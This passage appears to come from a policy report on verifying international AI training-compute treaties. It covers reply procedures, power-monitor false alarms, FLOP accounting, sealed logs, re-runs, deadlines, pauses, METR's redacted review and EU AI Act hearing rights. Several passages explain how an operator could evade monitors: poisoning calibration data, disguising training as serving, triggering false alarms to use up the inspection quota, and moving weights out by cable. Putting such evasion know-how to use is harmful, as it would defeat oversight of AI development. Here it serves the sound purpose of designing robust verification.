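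The other sources offer less on how a state could reply. In the executive summary of Scher and Thiergart's report, the data centre has to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, but there is no procedure if inspectors reject the argument. MIRI's *Summary* of the same report covers logs, re-running and secrecy but does not mention replies. Harack and colleagues devote sections to the burden of proving that something did not happen and to the conflict between transparency and security, but none of their section headings concerns a state's answer to a finding. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Its five categories of policies for keeping a site within an agreement do not include replies.

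The gap matters because most of these schemes require the state to account for its chips. An operator who cannot explain what they were doing faces consequences even if nobody finds a forbidden model, much as the IAEA Board can act when the agency cannot verify that nobody diverted plutonium. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes furthest by requiring an operator to switch off chips if the treaty's technical body decides that the available methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" about them. The state would then need to know exactly which assurance was missing.

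### Innocent explanations

Serving a model can look like training one. Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, as training does, while producing the answer depends more on memory speed. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of training, serving and other work. He then tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published for detecting training from electrical signals. One detected all three runs in which he had hidden training beside serving, but it also classed every sample of honest prompt-reading as training. The other misclassified only 2.4 per cent of those samples, but missed the hardest hidden run completely. Whether an honest state is wrongly accused of training could therefore depend on which of two reasonable classifiers the inspectors had installed.

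A state could answer this sort of alarm without revealing much. It could run a harmless model on long prompts while the inspectors watched their own instrument. If the alarm went off again, the original finding would be much weaker. To propose such a test, the state would need to know which classifier the inspectors used and what threshold they set. A state that was cheating could use the same information to disguise training better, and Kimpson did not test operators who adapt to the detector.

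Kimpson's own method learns only from declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. On a day of test recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training that he had inserted between periods of serving, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm on one chip is little evidence for a rate. But if 100,000 chips each raised false alarms that often, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour, so they would have to combine the signals before questioning anyone.

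The method also depends on a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip later spent idle. In a rougher test, a monitor with references from a few minutes of a single day rejected 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. A state that receives a finding from such a monitor should therefore ask when the inspectors made the recordings and whether the recordings covered every declared job. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, because it shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. The monitor also raised an alarm on a run that discarded every change to the weights and so trained nothing.

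Usage logs may have gaps because an operator promised its customers privacy. Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies let customers opt out of having their data stored, and suggest that operators might keep sensitive data for only a few days. If a finding arrived three weeks after the event, an honest operator could already have deleted the records that would clear it, and the deletion would look like concealment. Baker and colleagues also suggest that larger customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request, which would let a state fill some gaps from a source outside the operator's control.

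Chips sent for repair would be easier to explain. If cameras at a site with 100,000 chips saw 64 of them leave, serial numbers and a visit to the workshop should be enough to account for them. Sixty-four chips would also be of little use to a cheat. If each could perform 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of that rate, together they would do about 8 × 10^23 operations in a year, less than 1 per cent of a limit of 10^26. Reaching the limit in a year would take about 7,900 chips. Inspectors could set a threshold for missing chips, but they would have to count repeated small losses together, as with plutonium.

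It is harder to correct a finding that wrongly counts separate training runs as one. Suppose two teams each train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. If the limit applies to each run, both are legal, but an inspector who treats them as one run gets 1.2 × 10^26. The inspector has some reason to do this, because Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread a large run over several smaller sites. Records of traffic between the two groups of chips could show that they exchanged too little data to train one model. But these records would not help if the second team started from the first team's finished weights. Whether that counts as one run or two depends on the treaty's definition of a run, so the state would have to argue the point before the governing body.

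### A limit of 10^26 operations

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10^26 FLOP, and a state declares a 20-day run on 100,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, but the operator achieves only 40 per cent of it because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. Twenty days is 1.728 million seconds, so the total is about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the limit.

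Many AI chips can also work in a lower-precision mode, which uses shorter numbers to produce less exact results faster. If this mode doubled the speed and the operator still achieved 40 per cent of the peak, the same chips would do about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 20 days, passing the limit halfway through the fifteenth day. Counting the chips would not distinguish the two cases. Power readings alone might not either, because the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy depends on the type of operation.

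| Share of peak speed achieved | Total in the declared mode | Total in the faster mode |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 6.9 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 8.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 1.04 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The efficiency that inspectors assume matters nearly as much as the precision. Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly achieve around 50 per cent efficiency in training. Inspectors who fear hidden work have reason to assume a higher figure, but at 60 per cent they would accuse the state of a breach even if they accepted the declared mode. Baker and colleagues recognise that such high estimates could leave honest operators unable to account for all the computing attributed to them. They suggest assuming the best efficiency that engineers can achieve in practice, and helping less skilled operators to reach it.

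The state's own records could settle the case. Each training step takes a predictable number of operations, so both sides can calculate the total from the number of steps logged, without guessing the efficiency. If a step takes 10^21 operations, a log with 69,120 steps gives a total of 6.9 × 10^25, and one with 138,240 steps gives twice that. The log would also show whether the operator had switched modes partway through. If the operator used the faster mode for only the last seven days, the total would be about 9.3 × 10^25, which is still legal, but nine days would take it just over the limit.

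Inspectors would want to test the log, since the state could have written it after reading the draft finding. They could take a saved copy of the weights from the middle of the run and repeat the next few steps once in each precision mode. Each format rounds numbers differently, and Baker and colleagues list differences in precision among the reasons a repeated computation may not match the original. The mode that reproduced the next saved copy more closely would therefore probably be the one the operator had used.

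Disputes about how to count operations would remain after the facts were clear. Chips may repeat some calculations during training and so perform more operations than the model requires. The treaty would have to specify which total counts, and whether a low-precision operation counts as a full one. A state that admits to 1.4 × 10^26 operations but argues that each should count as half because it was low-precision has accepted the finding and is disputing the determination of non-compliance. The draft superintelligence treaty would let its technical body restrict the precision of chips, mainly to separate AI from other work. Such a restriction could also prevent this dispute by fixing the precision in advance.

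### Answering without giving away the model

The log that clears the state also reveals how large each training step was, and a rival could use that to estimate the size of the model. Repeating part of the run requires the code, the weights and some of the training data. Anyone who copied the weights could use the model without paying to train it. Records of serving the model to users may contain customers' medical details or a government's classified documents.

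Baker and colleagues would protect confidential information by limiting how much leaves the test. At the strictest setting, a computer that both sides trust would examine the records and report only whether the state had complied. That answer could not reveal the model's weights, but an innocent state would not learn from it what had gone wrong, and the governing body would have little to consider. A report of a few kilobytes could explain the result but might also expose an algorithm or fragments of training data. If doubts persisted, the two sides could let people read the records, starting with the operator's own staff. As a last resort, inspectors could read the code, which would end its confidentiality.

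However, a state may not have to explain everything its chips did. In 20 days, 100,000 chips provide 48 million chip-hours. In the faster mode, at 40 per cent of peak speed, 10^26 operations would take about 34.7 million of them. If inspectors suspected a secret training run, the state could answer by proving that a little over 13.3 million chip-hours went to something else, since too few would remain for a run above the limit. It could choose to disclose its least sensitive work, such as a public chatbot instead of a military project. If the inspectors assumed 60 per cent efficiency, the state would have to account for nearly 25 million chip-hours, so a lower, more realistic estimate would let it keep more of its work secret.

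### Records sealed in advance

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, would let a state keep a record secret and later prove that it had not changed it. A computer program turns the file into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The operator could give the inspectorate a fingerprint of each day's log. If a dispute arose, it would show the relevant log to a trusted computer, which would calculate the fingerprint again and compare the two. (A very short record, such as the name of a precision mode, would need some random text added, or inspectors could find it by trying every possibility.)

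Depositing fingerprints would help with replies like Syria's, which said that original documents did not exist or were out of reach. A state that had deposited a file's fingerprint could hardly claim that the file had never existed, though it could still claim to have lost it.

A fingerprint can show that a record has not changed, but not that it was true in the first place. In an experiment, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of honest work used to set a monitor's alarm threshold. The monitor then missed the hardest hidden run entirely. It raised no extra alarms on honest work, so nothing would have warned the inspectors. Kimpson proposes that inspectors witness the recording and later test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

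A record taken from the network cables depends less on the operator's honesty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device, still only a schematic design, that would capture a cluster's traffic and process it for checks that both sides could trust. Storage should not be a serious obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data for a month would add roughly 0.01 per cent to the cost of serving. Inspectors could also use a list of fingerprints to choose which data the operator had to keep, without seeing the contents.

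### Re-running the work in two places

Inspectors could test a long run with fairly little computation by repeating a random sample of it. The 20-day run in the example contains 28,800 minutes. If the operator has falsified the records for a tenth of them, inspectors who repeat 30 minutes chosen at random have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one minute with false records. If only 1 per cent are falsified, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A trusted facility with 1,000 similar chips, a hundredth of the original number, would need about 50 hours to repeat the 30 minutes.

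The facility could work that fast only if the operator had saved the weights at the start of each chosen minute. If the operator saved them once an hour, the facility would have to start from the previous copy and repeat an average of half an hour of training to reach the chosen minute. Thirty samples would then take about two months. A treaty that relies on re-running therefore has to specify, well before anyone suspects a breach, how often operators save the weights.

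The proposals generally rely on a single data centre that all sides trust. A second one, with different staff and equipment, would protect a state from an error or a hidden flaw in the first. The chemical convention provides similar protection by requiring at least two laboratories to analyse samples. Digital evidence has an advantage over the Iraqi warhead fragments because two data centres could work from exactly the same files.

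The inspectors and the state might still get slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation. Computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the result. Google trained its first Gemini model on equipment that repeats calculations exactly, but many AI chips give up that exactness for speed. The two sides would have to agree before any finding on how large a difference to tolerate, because afterwards the accused state would have a strong reason to dismiss a real mismatch as rounding.

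The second facility also doubles the number of places from which someone could steal the weights. That added risk seems worth taking when a state contests a serious finding, but not for routine checks. Neither option exists yet. Scher and Thiergart call even one mutually trusted facility "a tall order".

### METR and Anthropic

In one case, the subject of an AI assessment has already limited what the assessors published, though it was a company rather than a state and no treaty obliged it to give them access. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outsiders to check its work but cannot publish everything, and it names computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material.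 A state would need much the same information to answer a finding about training.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

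That right improves on the chemical and test-ban rules, which do not require a list of the changes made at a state's request. Readers of METR's assessment know where material was redacted, but they cannot judge the material itself, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR disagreed with the company even though the company controlled the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same terms, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

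Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had worked under terms that look harsher, since Anthropic could veto the whole review, but the company redacted nothing. Its feedback led METR to clarify some wording and improve its methodology but did not change the conclusions. However, the reviewers had less access than the later team and saw only the company's internal risk report. The comparison suggests that inspectors who see more may be able to publish less of what they see, though two reviews on different subjects cannot establish a rule.

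The redactions soon became a problem for people who had to act on the findings. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that reasons for withholding material from the public did not justify withholding it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

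The governing body of an AI treaty could, like the committee, receive a conclusion with the best evidence redacted. If the accused state disputed the conclusion, the body would be in a weaker position than the committee, because Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusion. A treaty could let the state remove secrets from the version sent to all members, provided that a few cleared experts from other governments could read the original and confirm that the cuts had not changed its meaning.

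## How long a reply may take while a model is being trained

Even a state that has seen all the evidence needs time to find the right log, check it and write an answer. Meanwhile, a cluster of AI chips can keep training a model, so the suspected breach may grow every day until the state replies.

### Time limits measured in operations

The cluster in the example has 100,000 chips, which together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The table compares the computation they could add to a training run within various treaty time limits with the assumed legal limit of 10^26 FLOP.

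| Time limit | What it applies to | Operations added | Share of the legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Test-ban treaty: clarifying an event, or commenting on a draft report | 6.9 × 10^24 | 7% |
| 5 days | A proposed AI treaty: clarifying a concern | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17% |
| 10 days | Chemical convention: clarifying a concern | 3.5 × 10^25 | 35% |
| 30 days | Chemical convention: routine report and the state's comments | 1.04 × 10^26 | 104% |
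| 60 days | Nuclear safeguards: usual limit for the statement of inspection results | 2.1 × 10^26 | 207% |

If the reply period is 30 days, a state could start and finish a run as large as the treaty allows before its reply is due. Whether a shorter period is safe depends on how much of the limit the run has used. If the alarm comes on day 20, when the run has reached 6.9 × 10^25, the cluster needs just under nine more days to reach the limit. A ten-day reply period is slightly too long, but a 48-hour period leaves the inspectors almost a week to judge the answer. If the run has reached 9.5 × 10^25, the cluster needs only 35 hours, so even 48 hours is too long.

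A treaty could therefore base the reply period on the number of operations remaining. Inspectors would have to assume the highest speed the chips could plausibly reach, because the actual speed may be in dispute. If the operator switched to the faster low-precision mode on day 20, the nine days would shrink to four and a half.

A fixed deadline also allows more training as clusters grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development by two rival countries, assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. If the example cluster grew that fast, it would be 16 times as powerful after two years and could complete a whole training run at the limit within 48 hours.

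Gan uses the model to ask how long such a pause could last. At the start of the pause, a country that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six, because its computing capacity would have kept growing. The less time the leader has to react, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to the countries. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months if a country can respond to a breach immediately, 14.8 months if responding takes one month, and 10.9 months if it takes two.

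A reply period would add to this delay if the country waited for the answer before resuming its own programme. A 30-day reply would then shorten the agreement by about four months. But in the model, every finding is true, so hearing the accused state has no benefit. With faulty sensors, two countries might restart a race because of a false finding, and waiting a month could be well worth it. The exact dates also depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring would more than make up for the wait, since the agreement would then last 30.6 months even with a one-month delay.

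### Unfinished runs and finished models

Stopping an unfinished run keeps its total training compute from growing, and the operator can resume from a saved copy if the state's reply clears the run. Once the run is over, the danger is that the state will copy or move the weights, or use the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send to another site in about 27 minutes.

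Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a system that catches a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants checks during training and a rapid challenge process. If inspectors discover a run a month after it ended, giving the state an extra week to reply probably adds less danger than it would have during training, because the state has already had a month to copy the model. The state could still use the week to delete records or run the model.

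Searching people at the gate would catch a technician carrying hard drives, but not a transfer by cable, so inspectors would also have to monitor or disconnect the site's outside network connections.

### Short deadlines and parallel reporting

The five-day limit in the table comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that MIRI researchers released in November 2025. A government with a concern would notify the suspected state, the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time, so the Council could start work before the state replied. The suspected state would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The drafters halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and they think even five may be too long.

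The draft treaty sets a much lower limit on training, 10^24 FLOP. The example cluster would reach it in about seven hours and could perform 17 times as many operations in five days. But the treaty would keep clusters of that size under continuous monitoring, so the five days matter more at a hidden site. The draft measures capacity in Nvidia H100 chips, which are about as fast as those in the example. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would take 29 days to reach the limit, so they could do about a sixth of that computation in five days. A site with 10,000 would reach the limit in under three days. The drafters expect a site with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find but are unsure about one with 1,000.

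The deadline for inspections has a larger gap, because a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council calling for a challenge inspection, but the draft gives the Council no deadline for deciding whether to call one. The draft also requires the Council to decide by consensus. Its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. *Article X*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority, but in a council of two, both members would still have to agree.

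The drafters hope the short deadlines will lead governments to wait for a ruling before acting alone. The draft allows a government with credible evidence of a serious breach to take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort. The government should normally try sanctions or other pressure first, but it can skip these in an emergency, and the article does not require it to hear the accused state. A late reply could therefore have much more serious consequences than under the chemical convention.

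A deadline can also be too short for an innocent state to produce the evidence that would clear it. Re-running a sample of the example run would take about 50 hours, so a 48-hour deadline would pass before the test finished. A better rule would require the logs and a list of saved copies within 48 hours and set a separate deadline for the re-run.

### Preserving the evidence

An interim measure is a temporary step that applies while the state prepares its reply. The least burdensome is an order not to delete or alter anything, including job logs, saved weights, network records and customer data due for deletion. For a similar purpose, the nuclear protocol lets inspectors seek urgent access before they hear an explanation.

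Operators would already have much of this material. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* reports that companies constantly save logs from experiments, and that most record employees' screens and keystrokes. A preservation order would mainly suspend routine deletion. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that could preserve evidence from the chips themselves by saving snapshots of their memory. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

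Storage would cost little compared with the run. Suppose that once an hour the operator saves everything it needs to resume training, and each copy takes up 10 terabytes. A 20-day run produces 480 copies, or 4,800 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing them costs $96,000 a month. An honest state would then have the material for a re-run.

States with secrets would worry about what inspectors might do with the preserved records. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. Keeping the records in the building under a joint seal would also help. The draft superintelligence treaty already forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training facility.

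A finished model's weights may prove the breach, but preserving them as evidence is dangerous because the operator can use them as long as it holds them. Inspectors could seal one copy and watch the operator delete the others, although they could not be certain of having found them all.

### Inspectors who stay on site

Inspectors who already work at a data centre could enforce a preservation order within minutes. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a precedent from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

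The missile inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles but could not enter the factory. A data centre would need closer supervision, because its most important product can be sent out over a cable. The draft superintelligence treaty would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would also have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in writing before it began. To get that approval, the state would have to provide the code, the data and an estimate of the operations, so much of its explanation would already be on file if an alarm was raised.

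Resident inspectors would also let the state answer small questions informally. If the power readings looked odd at 3 a.m., an inspector could ask the shift manager and check the log immediately. If inspectors had to wait 24 hours for access, the example cluster could perform another 3.5 × 10^24 operations in that time.

Staffing would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Resident inspectors would also not help at undeclared sites.

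### Pausing the run

The total compute used in training keeps growing while the state replies unless the run is paused. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" for runs above agreed thresholds. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, six include challenge inspections and four include switches that disable chips. Once the chips are in monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point, so it is harder to decide who may order a shutdown and how long it may last.

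A pause in training could cost an innocent state a lot of money. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $200,000 an hour, which comes to $9.6 million for 48 hours, $48 million for ten days and $144 million for 30 days. A state that fell behind a rival might consider the loss much greater. The operator could reduce the loss by giving the chips permitted work, such as serving an existing model, if inspectors could reliably distinguish that work from training. With half the chips in use, a 30-day pause would waste $72 million.

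False alarms would multiply these losses. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 inspections raised about 20 false alarms. If each one stopped a cluster of 100,000 chips for 30 days, the innocent states would lose about $2.9 billion in total, compared with about $190 million for two-day pauses. A better rule would be to pause a run only if it could pass the limit before inspectors had time to judge the reply. The run at 6.9 × 10^25 could continue for several days under supervision, while the one at 9.5 × 10^25 should probably stop at once.

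The inspectors need a deadline too. If a pause lasts until they have judged the reply, they can do a lot of harm just by reading slowly. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the technical body may pause a run that shows worrying capabilities or behaviour "until it deems it safe" to continue. The article granting this power sets no time limit and gives the state no right to be heard. Under the same draft, emergency changes to the training limit lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. A pause could lapse in the same way, perhaps after five days.

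Each Council member could also veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States and China could protect their own training runs in a way that states outside the Council could not. A compensation fund for false alarms would make pauses fairer to those states, although an inspectorate that had to pay into it might hesitate to act on a real breach.

### Hearing rights under the EU AI Act

EU law already separates urgent measures against AI companies from the slower process that leads to a fine. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 94 covers providers' general procedural rights, and Article 101 requires the Commission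 to send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard before imposing a fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing, up from 14 in an earlier version described by the law firm CMS. The provider can request an extension before the deadline, and the European Commission must consider whether the extra time would harm its investigation. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence, which must be proportionate in length.

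The provider also sees more of the evidence than an accused state usually does. It can obtain every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential details removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read the full file if they agree not to share its contents with the provider. This arrangement would be harder to copy in an AI treaty, because governments may doubt that another state's experts would keep what they read from their own government.

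The example cluster could perform 7.3 × 10^25 operations in 21 days, but the reply period delays only the fine. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if an infringement appears likely at first sight and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The regulation's example of such a measure is keeping a model off the market, and it does not mention stopping the model's training. The provision sets no expiry date for interim measures and does not require a hearing beforehand.

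An AI treaty could divide the process in the same way, allowing hours to preserve records or order a short pause, and weeks to decide whether the state had broken its obligations. The treaty would be harder to enforce because the Commission has legal authority over companies that sell in the EU, whereas an international inspectorate would usually need the accused government's help to stop a training run.

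### Alarms that start an inspection

Waiting for one government to accuse another can take longer than any reply period. In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed that unusual computing activity should trigger challenge inspections automatically. A monitoring network would combine data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use with readings that operators volunteered. The proposal draws on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Among these, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The proposal's main argument is that governments avoid requesting challenge inspections when the suspected state has a powerful ally. A state might also answer more candidly if a sensor, rather than a rival's accusation, had prompted the inspection.

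One objection to automatic triggers is that they would produce more false alarms. A government usually weighs its evidence before making an accusation, but an automatic system reacts to any reading that crosses the threshold. Suppose a country has 200 monitored sites, and the system checks each one every hour. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the country will have about 175 false alarms a year. The draft superintelligence treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections in a country each year, so false alarms would use up the quota in about six weeks. A cheating state could even provoke false alarms early in the year to keep inspectors away later.

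Requiring a second signal would reduce the number of unnecessary inspections. If that signal had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly confirming a false alarm, and its errors were independent of the first signal's, the country would have fewer than two a year. But if each signal detected 90 per cent of real breaches, only 81 per cent would set off both. The errors also may not be independent, since a heatwave or a software update could disturb several readings at once.

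Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work. Under a cautious design, a single alarm would lead only to preserving the records and sending the state a question. Inspectors would visit only after a second signal or a poor reply, unless the run was close to the limit. At the assumed false alarm rate, the average site would have to answer slightly less than one unnecessary question a year.
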